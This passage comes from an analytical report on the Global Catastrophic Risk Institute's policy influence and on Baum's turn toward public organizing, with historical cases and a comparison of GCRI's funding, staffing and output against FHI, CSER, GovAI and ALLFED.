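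| Near-term and long-term AI | Later papers with similar proposals | No clear example | Article by Baum in the Bulletin, 2016 |

The table leaves out many ordinary academic citations, and its entries vary in strength as evidence. A talk shows only that people had a chance to listen, and a similar proposal may have been made independently. None of the six has a well-documented role in a law, a treaty or a technical standard.

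Everitt, Lea and Hutter cited the AGI survey twice in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, a 2018 overview for researchers new to the field. In the introduction, they recommended it as an inventory of AGI projects and their attitudes to ethics and safety. In the policy section, they cited it to show that AGI is a distinct undertaking with its own risks and ethical issues, but remarked that one could say public policy on AGI "does not exist".

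Baum had written the survey partly for people who might draft such a policy, but there were hardly any. It was still useful to researchers as a reference, although the review's main subject, how to design a safe AGI, did not depend on it. Everitt and colleagues also named four organizations that work on AI and its effects (the Future of Humanity Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute) but did not name GCRI, whose research they had used.

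GCRI had more contact with officials on nuclear weapons than on any other subject. Between April 2014 and May 2015, Baum spoke at four diplomatic meetings, according to his curriculum vitae. One was a meeting of experts that the United States hosted for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Two were sessions at UN meetings on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, where the campaign group People for Nuclear Disarmament hosted him. The fourth was the Austrian foreign ministry's conference in Vienna on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons.

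Baum's talk to the Security Council experts followed the strategy of the far future paper. Nuclear powers are unlikely to disarm for the sake of distant generations, but they might want a way to deter their enemies without risking a nuclear winter, which he called "winter-safe deterrence". His article on it was a finalist for a prize for the year's best article in *Contemporary Security Policy*. It drew enough criticism for the journal to run a symposium and the Bulletin to run a debate, but no nuclear power is known to have changed its arsenal because of it.

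The Vienna conference is the closest GCRI came to a major decision. Austria ended it with a pledge to work for a legal ban on nuclear weapons, and Baum published an article urging other countries to support the pledge. The campaign led to a UN treaty banning the weapons in 2017, though no nuclear-armed country has joined. But the Red Cross and many campaigners had already made the humanitarian case at two earlier conferences, in Norway and Mexico, and Austria would very probably have made its pledge even if Baum had not attended.

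Funding is better evidence of official interest than an invitation. The Department of Homeland Security gave GCRI three successive grants for its work on emerging technologies and also paid for a study of authentication failures in computer infrastructure. Someone in the department evidently thought the first project was worth continuing, but the grants don't show what anyone did with the results. They are also little evidence of demand for GCRI's work on nuclear war or AGI projects.

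Press coverage can be a poor guide to influence. Baum's *Bio* lists the Associated Press, NBC News, Politico and Wired among the outlets that have featured his work. But on his website he singles out the extensive media coverage of a 2011 study of whether contact with extraterrestrials would help or harm humanity. The biography also describes his talks, journals and advisory boards, but does not name a decision that GCRI changed.

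That doesn't prove there wasn't one. Officials rarely publish their reasons for rejecting a bad idea, and a conversation can influence them more than a paper they cite. Still, after 15 years an institute would normally know its clearest successes and have good reason to publicize them.

### Barrett's route into standards and government

Barrett may have had more influence through his other jobs than through GCRI's papers. At the University of California, Berkeley, he led the writing of a guide to managing the risks of general-purpose AI models. It built on the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency, NIST, published in January 2023. The framework is general enough to cover a hiring tool or a medical scanner, and the guide adds advice for developers whose models can do many things, including some that could cause a catastrophe.

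This kind of work can reach people whom academic papers usually don't. A company's risk manager may never read a journal article about fault trees, but she might follow a checklist for identifying the ways a model could cause severe harm and deciding beforehand when the risk is too high. If customers or regulators expect companies to follow the guidance, this mainstreaming can influence even firms that have no interest in catastrophic risk.

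The guidance is voluntary, though, and a company can adopt the vocabulary without changing what it builds. Most of the credit belongs to Berkeley and Barrett's co-authors there, but GCRI can reasonably claim a share because Barrett had spent years as its director of research working out how to apply risk analysis to advanced AI.

Barrett next worked in government, at the cybersecurity agency's National Risk Management Center, which analyzes dangers to critical infrastructure such as power and communications. There he could ask his usual questions while officials were still deciding. Advice of this kind seldom leaves a public record, so outsiders can't tell how much difference it makes. His move was also a serious loss for GCRI, where he had been research director.

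Other people have taken GCRI's ideas elsewhere, or at least had the chance to. Jonas Schuett wrote two 2021 papers with Baum and others, on certifying AI systems and on how to make AI companies serve the public interest. Two years later, he led the study of best practices at AGI companies. According to Baum, the advising program had supported more than 300 people by 2026. But an institute that attracts capable people overstates its influence if it takes credit for their careers. Barrett already had a doctorate in engineering and public policy before he co-founded GCRI, and Schuett might have studied AI companies anyway.

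### Baum's criticism of his own profession

Since April 2025, Baum has published seven articles in a series on democracy and global catastrophic risk. The first covered the decline of public participation and what Baum calls "my own uncomfortable role" in it. He thinks neutral experts have no organized public behind their advice, not that the advice is bad.

Organized citizens can elect better politicians, press those in office to vote for better policies, and build the local groups that some policies need in order to work. Experts would still have an important job, because the results depend on what citizens fight for.

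The later articles deal with the obstacles. One covers political corruption and how people can resist wealthy interests. Another, on what Baum calls "statusquotastrophe", discusses research finding that many Americans already consider their situation catastrophic. People who feel that way have little reason to protect the status quo from an asteroid. Baum proposes a new political program, "democratic welfarism", to replace the free-market politics of recent decades. He wants to improve ordinary people's lives while reducing catastrophic risk. In 2015 he advised researchers to start with what people care about, and he now applies that reasoning to voters as well as officials.

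In between, he had tried to persuade the people who build AI. Everitt and colleagues describe a 2017 paper in which Baum worried that regulation might backfire by making researchers look for ways around it. He preferred to change their social norms so that they would want to build safe AI. His new position gives a much larger role to outside pressure.

Baum was interested in public participation long before he criticized his own profession. In 2009, 46 students in his introductory geography course at Penn State published 49 opinion articles and letters in newspapers. In 2012, he chaired a conference session on technocracy and democracy in risk management. GCRI's work with officials became his main way of trying to influence policy, but it was not his only one.

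*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) also criticized how the field gives advice, calling for a more diverse field and more democratic policy recommendations. Cremer and Kemp both worked at university centers on existential risk, at Oxford and Cambridge. They were mainly concerned with who decides what the field recommends, while Baum is concerned with who will fight for the recommendations afterward. A small group of experts could satisfy Baum by persuading a million people to support its plan, but Cremer and Kemp would still object if those people had no say in it.

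Baum's diagnosis has good support. Columbia World Projects (2026) brought together nearly 100 researchers, organizers and civic leaders over two years to discuss how to repair American democracy. It reports that participation has shrunk to occasional acts such as voting or donating, and that only 10% of Americans approved of Congress in April 2026.

The same project gives reasons to doubt that organizing will be enough. Gerrymandering, in which politicians draw electoral districts to favor their own side, can stop a change in public opinion from changing who holds power. Some participants wanted local groups to work with the national parties, while others feared that the parties would take them over. Columbia World Projects also warns against romanticizing civic groups, which can entrench the power of people who already have it. For instance, retired homeowners with free evenings may organize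 more easily than night-shift workers, so more participation does not necessarily give everyone a fairer hearing.

### The nuclear freeze

Baum's main historical example is the American campaign for nuclear arms control in the 1980s, which he thinks may have prevented a large nuclear war. Its central demand was a freeze, in which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people marched to Central Park in June 1982, in a protest that The Nation (2025) presents as a model for today. That November, voters approved freeze proposals in eight of the nine states that voted on them. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate did not, and the two countries never agreed to a freeze.

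The movement may still have changed policy. Jeffrey Knopf, a political scientist who studied the effect of protest on American arms control, concluded that it had helped push the government toward negotiations. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the movement even more credit, arguing in his earlier books that public pressure was a major reason governments held back from nuclear war. In *Eighty Years of Nuclear Terror* (2026), he writes that the world has been "living on borrowed time" since 1945. Wittner sits on the board of a peace group's education fund, so his sympathies are with the protesters, but he bases his case on extensive archival research.

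The timing allows other explanations. Ronald Reagan easily won reelection in 1984 against an opponent who supported a freeze. The treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles came in 1987, long after the marches had ended and more than two years after Mikhail Gorbachev took power. Some historians give most of the credit to Gorbachev and others to Reagan's military buildup. Protest could have made it easier for Reagan to accept a deal even if it wasn't why Gorbachev offered one.

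Experts also influenced the Soviet side directly. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista showed how Soviet and Western scientists, physicians and peace activists worked together and persuaded Soviet leaders on questions such as nuclear testing and missile defense. They succeeded partly because power in the Soviet Union was so centralized that organizing voters would have been no use, but a few well-placed people could change policy.

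The freeze campaign began when Randall Forsberg, a defense analyst who had just started a small research institute, wrote the proposal in 1980 and took it to peace groups. Her technical knowledge helped her find a demand simple enough for a ballot paper but specific enough for negotiators to discuss. The campaign needed both the analyst and the organizers, and it is probably the best precedent for what Baum now wants to do.

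### Climate policy after 2010

Baum's second example is American climate policy. In his account, advocates failed when they relied on a narrow insider strategy and succeeded once they involved the grassroots.

The failure was the attempt to limit emissions through a national carbon market. Large environmental groups negotiated the approach with major companies, and the House passed a bill in June 2009. Baum supported it at the time, and Baum's *Publications* lists articles for newspapers in Texas, North Carolina and Pennsylvania that urged the Senate to pass it. Senate leaders gave up in July 2010. In a 2013 report, the political scientist Theda Skocpol argued that supporters had put too much faith in bargaining among insiders and had no broad movement to match the one that opposed them. Baum's view is very similar.

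Others have blamed the recession or the need for 60 votes in the Senate. Both matter for the comparison with the later success, which was presumably the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. That law followed years of protest by young climate activists, but solar power had also become much cheaper, and the law's supporters used a procedure that required only a simple majority. The law also gave people subsidies, which are more popular than a price on carbon. The activists probably did a lot to make climate change a priority for Democrats, but insiders still had to get the bill through, and its final form came out of private talks between Senators Chuck Schumer and Joe Manchin.

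In July 2025, Congress ended or cut back many of the law's clean energy subsidies. The cuts weaken Baum's claim that the grassroots strategy succeeded, but they also illustrate his point that a policy needs defenders after it passes. The subsidies were supposed to create such defenders in the places that received factories, but those defenders weren't strong enough to prevent the cuts.

The two cases show that mass participation can help, but not how often, because campaigns that won are much easier to remember than the many that organized people and got nothing. A fair test would list all the campaigns on catastrophic risks, choose those with and without much public participation, and compare how many reached their goals. Even that comparison could mislead, because issues that are easy to win might also attract more people.

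Baum's current example is opposition to data centers, which he says is changing policy and hurting AI companies' business. Many residents object to higher electricity bills or noise and may have no opinion about superintelligence. By the reasoning of the far future paper, their opposition matters for its effect on risk, whatever their motives. That effect could be small if companies build the same data centers in another state or country.

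### When to go straight to officials

Experts can reduce some catastrophic risks without a popular movement. Baum noted in 2015 that NASA's search for large asteroids had greatly lowered the estimated risk of a major collision in the next century. Astronomers made the case for the search, Congress supported it, and few voters had to think about it. It was cheap, and no powerful industry stood to lose from it. Public organizing matters more when a policy threatens someone's profits, as AI regulation does.

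Some advice is also too urgent or specialized for a public campaign. For example, GCRI recommends that astronomers warn military leaders about incoming objects that could look like an attack. This requires a few agencies to agree on whom to call. A march would add little, and months of public argument could make the officials more defensive.

Citizens can also be wrong about risk, as Baum thinks opponents of nuclear power are. A movement that has spent years building support for a mistaken position can find it hard to abandon that position, since its leaders would have to disappoint members who trusted them. Experts make mistakes too, but an adviser can usually correct a report more easily than an organizer can persuade a movement's members to change their minds.

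Neutrality also has practical value. An adviser whom both parties trust can keep working after an election, while one who campaigns against the government may lose access just when it is about to make a dangerous decision. Baum would answer that access is of little use if officials ignore the advice. He is probably right about an administration that has no interest in expert opinion, but administrations in the United States change, and the next one may remember which advisers stayed neutral.

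Organizing also takes money and skills that most researchers lack. Ploughshares' *Approaches for the Anti-Nuclear Movement* calls for much more effort to build power outside Washington, but warns that organizing is hard and that organizers need pay and training. Speakers at some of the huge 2025 protests against the Trump administration mentioned nuclear weapons and military spending, but The Nation found that these issues got too little attention.

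Warnings about catastrophe may not mobilize the public either. Trippenbach and colleagues write that people fail to respond to the idea of extinction from AI because they avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection to their own lives. An organizer would therefore have to talk about jobs or electricity bills, and work on risks with no such connection, such as dark comets, would still depend on experts.

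Some experts now want both public pressure and private advice. In July 2025, about 60 nuclear specialists and 20 Nobel laureates met in Chicago and wrote a two-page list of steps for world leaders to take, according to Truthout's *Scientists Say Public Engagement and Pressure Are Key to Reducing Nuclear Risks*. As the headline indicates, the scientists did not expect leaders to take these steps without public pressure.

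Citizens' assemblies offer another way to combine the two. Organizers choose residents at random, let them question experts and ask them to agree on recommendations. *Democratic Resilience*, a post on the EA Forum, cites a 2023 study which found that such assemblies in the European Union recommended stricter climate policies than their governments adopted. But the governments were free to ignore the recommendations, and a group of a hundred residents that disbands afterward can't provide the lasting political force that Baum thinks good policy needs.

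## Small independent institutes and university centers compared

GCRI might have had more influence with a university's name or more money. Four other organizations that study catastrophic risk provide some evidence. Oxford housed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) until 2024, and Cambridge houses the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which studies how governments and companies should manage AI, began inside FHI and became independent in 2021. ALLFED, which works on feeding people after a catastrophe, is independent.

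These organizations are closely connected. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh helped run FHI, became CSER's founding executive director, advises GCRI and sits on GovAI's board. The foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has funded FHI, GovAI and work at CSER. The five therefore aren't independent tests of how to run an institute.

### Staff, money and legal form

GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the clearest financial accounts. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by a longtime FHI researcher, lists grants and donations of about £4.4 million up to 2016, or roughly £400,000 a year. The best evidence of ALLFED's budget is *ALLFED emergency appeal*, in which Denkenberger (2025) asked for $800,000 and warned that ALLFED would have to halve its budget without new money. That implies a budget of about $1.6 million.

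The cost of a university center is harder to isolate, because the university may pay for rooms and administration that don't appear in the center's grants. CSaP, another Cambridge center, names at least ten CSER members on its undated page *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*.

| | GCRI | FHI | CSER | GovAI | ALLFED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 5 (2021); 1 (end of 2024) | 3 researchers and a director (about 2006); about 40 (about 2019) | At least 10 (undated) | About 30 (start of 2025); 40 (end of 2025) | – |
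| Yearly spending | About $400,000 (2021) | About £400,000 in income (average, 2006–2016) | – | $11.9 million (2025) | About $1.6 million (2025, inferred) |
| Main funders | Irlam foundation, Survival and Flourishing Fund (2011–2024) | Oxford Martin School (to 2016), then Open Philanthropy | Open Philanthropy among others (2024) | Coefficient Giving, Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy (2025) | Grants and donations (2025) |
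| Legal host | Fiscal sponsor | University of Oxford | University of Cambridge | Oxford until 2021, then none | None; separate UK charity |
| Output | 9 publications (2021); 5 (2024) | 88 papers, chapters and books (November 2005–July 2007) | Papers, commentary and a conference (2024) | 28 publications (2025) | Studies of food trade, infrastructure loss and seaweed; pilot projects (2025) |
| Continuity | Active since 2011 | 2005–2024 | Active since 2012 | Active since 2018; new director in 2021 | Still active in November 2025 |

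In 2025, GovAI spent about 30 times as much as GCRI did at its peak. GovAI's facilities and equipment, including a new London office, cost $2.4 million, a fifth of its spending and six times GCRI's peak budget. GCRI was small even compared with other small independent groups. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which studies how advanced AI could cause suffering on a vast scale, budgeted £1.5 million for expenses in its *2025 Budget*, including £880,000 for employees.

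### Where publications and citations come from

GCRI and ALLFED look much stronger in a count of publications. Jehn and colleagues searched OpenAlex, a free catalog of research, for works that mention "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and narrowed 3,437 results to 1,105. The number of works per year rose from about 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. The two most prolific authors were Baum and David Denkenberger, a co-founder of ALLFED.

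Oxford leads in citations, however. Jehn and colleagues found that the most prominent works were the 2002 paper in which Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk", the 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, and Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has more citations than any of them. Bostrom founded FHI and Ord worked there, but the 2002 paper isn't FHI work because it appeared three years before the institute opened.

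The later books probably owe more to FHI. According to Sandberg, Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew until it became *Superintelligence*, published in 2014. Few people can spend five years on a book without secure funding. FHI had multi-year grants from the Martin School, whereas most of GCRI's grants lasted about a year.

The search probably favors GCRI, because it finds only works that use the field's own terms, and one of those terms is in GCRI's name. For example, it missed a paper on growing seaweed after a nuclear war, which contains neither term. Jehn and colleagues also note that most research on nuclear war falls outside their dataset. None of the 28 publications GovAI lists for 2025 has either term in its title, so a similar search today could easily miss much of its work.

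OpenAlex also leaves out posts on online forums, where much technical research on AI safety appears, as well as newspaper articles and blogs. Most of what Baum has written for GCRI since 2025 is commentary of this kind. OpenAlex doesn't record which center within a university an author belongs to, so it can't separate FHI's publications from the rest of Oxford's.

Jehn and colleagues name ALLFED, GCRI, CSER and FHI as the field's key institutions. They know the field well but are not neutral. Five of the nine authors worked at ALLFED or CSER, and the paper thanks Baum and Denkenberger for feedback. The data and code are public, so anyone can check the counts.

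### The cost of a publication

Dividing spending by publications gives these rough figures:

| | Spending | Publications | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHI, November 2005–July 2007 | About £325,000 | 88 | About £3,700 |
| GCRI, 2018 | About $140,000 | 6 | About $23,000 |
| GCRI, 2021 | About $400,000 | 9 | About $44,000 |
| GovAI, 2025 | $11.9 million | 28 | About $425,000 |

The FHI figure is the least reliable. It is calculated as if FHI spent its first £1.3 million from the Martin School evenly over 2006 to 2012, and it leaves out other income, such as European money for research on human enhancement. FHI's 88 publications also include 43 book chapters and non-journal articles.

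GovAI's figure includes much more than research. In 2025 it ran three-month fellowships for 74 or 81 people (its report gives both numbers), advised governments and AI companies, and moved its main office. At the end of the year, 17 of its 40 staff were on the research team. If research took the same share of the money, each publication cost about $180,000, still four times GCRI's figure for 2021.

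Joint work makes the comparison even less reliable. One of GovAI's 28 publications has 44 authors, and two are part of the International AI Safety Report, a large project led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. GCRI's papers cost it little partly because other employers paid many of the co-authors.

Even exact costs would be a poor measure of value. Suppose one institute spends $400,000 on ten papers that nobody uses, while another spends the same amount on a single report that leads two nuclear powers to give their leaders more time to check whether an alarm is false. The first institute's publications each cost a tenth as much, but only the second institute has made anyone safer. Judging institutes by cost per publication would also encourage them to split their findings into as many papers as possible.

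GovAI reports a more useful result for its fellowships: about 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year later. But GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025, more than 200 for each place, and people who win a place might have found good jobs without the fellowship. GCRI has published nothing comparable about the people it advises.

### Whether a university's name helps

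A university can make an unusual subject respectable. Sandberg recalls that people once sneered at many of FHI's topics. Later, FHI researchers spoke to the British Parliament, Bostrom addressed a UN meeting, and Britain's prime minister quoted Ord's book in a speech to the General Assembly. The European Research Council also gave FHI €2 million to study decisions under extreme uncertainty. While GovAI was still at Oxford, it said its connections with the university's politics and computer science departments were increasingly productive.

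But GovAI has gained influence since leaving Oxford. Markus Anderljung, its director of policy and research, served as a vice-chair in drafting the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the British minister for AI spoke at a GovAI event in 2025. GovAI may have kept some of Oxford's prestige, since its director has an Oxford doctorate and Ord sits on its board.

The Future of Life Institute is a clearer counterexample. It has never belonged to a university, yet leading AI companies answer its questionnaires. GCRI's lack of a university therefore can't be the only reason that the 2018 review of AGI safety named the Future of Life Institute but not GCRI. A university's name probably matters most to a new organization with no track record.

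### Freedom to hire and to choose a subject

Oxford's rules severely limited FHI's hiring. According to Sandberg, FHI found it nearly impossible to appoint senior researchers whose discipline belonged to another faculty, and could not hire people without a conventional academic background. Open Philanthropy gave FHI £13.3 million in 2018, then the largest donation in the philosophy faculty's history. Much of the money went unspent because the faculty had too few administrators to handle the hiring and, in 2020, froze hiring and fundraising.

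Sandberg also describes a small grant that took 308 emails to reach FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. At five minutes an email, that is more than three working days. This is FHI's side of the story, and Sandberg admits that FHI neglected its relationship with the faculty and made serious mistakes in communicating with the rest of the university.

Sandberg says that GovAI left Oxford to escape such restrictions. GovAI gave a more specific reason in its 2021 announcement. Allan Dafoe, its founder and director, had the chance to take a senior role at DeepMind, and Oxford would not let him hold both positions. Garfinkel writes that Dafoe became GovAI's president after the move. A rule against holding both jobs can be frustrating, but it also protects an institute that advises on AI regulation from a conflict of interest, and GovAI lost that protection when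 it left Oxford.

GovAI has used its freedom to hire. Its research team grew from 11 to 17 in 2025, and it planned to expand the team by another 25% to 50% in 2026. GCRI was just as free to hire but couldn't afford to.

Independence has not guaranteed freedom to choose research subjects either. GCRI became mostly an AI institute for a time because its main funder paid for work on AI. FHI had more freedom inside Oxford once Open Philanthropy gave it unrestricted money. Its researchers could study whether digital minds deserve moral consideration, or what physical limits a future civilization would face. In its early years, when money was tighter, FHI had taken on less relevant research to pay its bills. For both institutes, funding terms seem to have mattered more than the legal host.

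Sandberg thinks Oxford's hiring rules also kept FHI from employing people from under-represented groups. An independent institute can avoid such rules but still have a narrow range of researchers. Jehn and colleagues estimate that about 85% of authors on food and resilience, ALLFED's main area, are men, compared with about 75% in the field as a whole.

### Responding quickly

A small independent institute has few people to consult and doesn't need a university's approval, so it can change its plans quickly, as GCRI did after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

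FHI responded quickly to COVID-19 even though it was near its largest size and belonged to a slow-moving university. In early 2020 its biosafety team noticed the outbreak and warned colleagues to prepare to work from home. FHI researchers then set up a forecasting project that provided analysis for officials from several governments and reached 10,000 users a day, according to Sandberg. GCRI would have struggled to do this even slowly, because such a project needs several people with the right skills who are already working together when the emergency begins.

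GCRI was also slow on large projects, and never put numbers into its 2018 models of nuclear war. Being small helps an institute decide quickly, but how fast it finishes the work depends on how many people it has. FHI's worst delays, which involved contracts and payments, came from Oxford's procedures and not from FHI's size.

### Depending on one or two people

GCRI is an extreme example of this weakness because Baum is the only person on its core team. ALLFED has more people, but Jehn and colleagues found that a small group of authors had written most of the papers in its area, and Denkenberger has published more than anyone else in that group.

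GovAI shows that a fairly small organization can survive the loss of its leader. It left Oxford and replaced its director in the same year. Ben Garfinkel, who took over from Dafoe, had already been there for five years, and three senior colleagues handled much of the move. Garfinkel calls managing these changes the institute's main priority for 2021. GovAI was much smaller then than it is now. The EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* reports that its three main funders had given it less than $4 million in total by July 2022. That is about a third of what GovAI spent in 2025 alone.

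About 80% of that early money came from Open Philanthropy, so GovAI depended heavily on one funder even as it became less dependent on its founder. At ALLFED, Denkenberger linked a 2025 funding shortfall to donors moving their money toward AI safety. By November, ALLFED expected its major funders to support it again, but it was still looking for more money.

Size did not protect the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) from closure. It had grown to about 40 staff and had millions of pounds to spend, but it lost many of its researchers after the hiring freeze. In late 2023 the philosophy faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed in April 2024. Some of its work continued elsewhere, including at GovAI, which had been FHI's largest team. In its closing statement, FHI says that AI companies, government agencies and nonprofits now study subjects that once had only a precarious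 place in a philosophy department.

### Size, money, legal form and subject

FHI around 2019 and GovAI in 2025 are the best pair for judging the effect of legal form. Both had about 40 staff, worked on AI, and relied heavily on the same foundation. FHI had money it could not spend, while GovAI nearly doubled its spending in a year. This strongly suggests that leaving Oxford made growth easier. However, interest in AI had also risen enormously by 2025, and a university might have found ways to expand an AI center by then.

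Independent institutes take several legal forms. GCRI operates under its fiscal sponsor's charitable status. ALLFED has its own US tax number, according to Pledgeling's *Allfed Institute*, and ALLFED UK (2024) is a separate charity with three trustees. GovAI left Oxford in 2021 but describes 2025 as its first full year as an independent organization. It completed its first audit that year, expanded its recruitment and personnel teams, and recently hired a general counsel. A fiscal sponsor's fee costs much less than this kind of administration, and GCRI would have gained little from building something similar for five people.

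The effect of an institute's subject on its funding is easiest to see among the independent bodies. GovAI works on AI and has grown fast. ALLFED works on food and nearly had to halve its budget when donors turned to AI. But an AI focus does not guarantee funding. All of GCRI's 2021 publications were on AI, and it still had to shrink. GovAI had a clearer specialty than GCRI, ran a training program, and could offer people jobs. Baum's former co-author Jonas Schuett, now Jonas Freund, leads GovAI's risk management team.

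FHI helped to establish the field even though it had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in its first years, fewer people than GCRI had at its peak. Its average income up to 2016 was about five times the average of GCRI's listed grants, but it also received support for several years at a time, which its researchers could use for books and other long projects. Sandberg thinks long-term funding with few restrictions on subject is worth more than a large sum.

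It is hard to say what GCRI lost by staying outside a university. A university post might have paid Baum's salary and given him time for longer projects, but it could also have brought teaching duties and rules like those that frustrated FHI. It would not have made funders more interested in research that compares risks.
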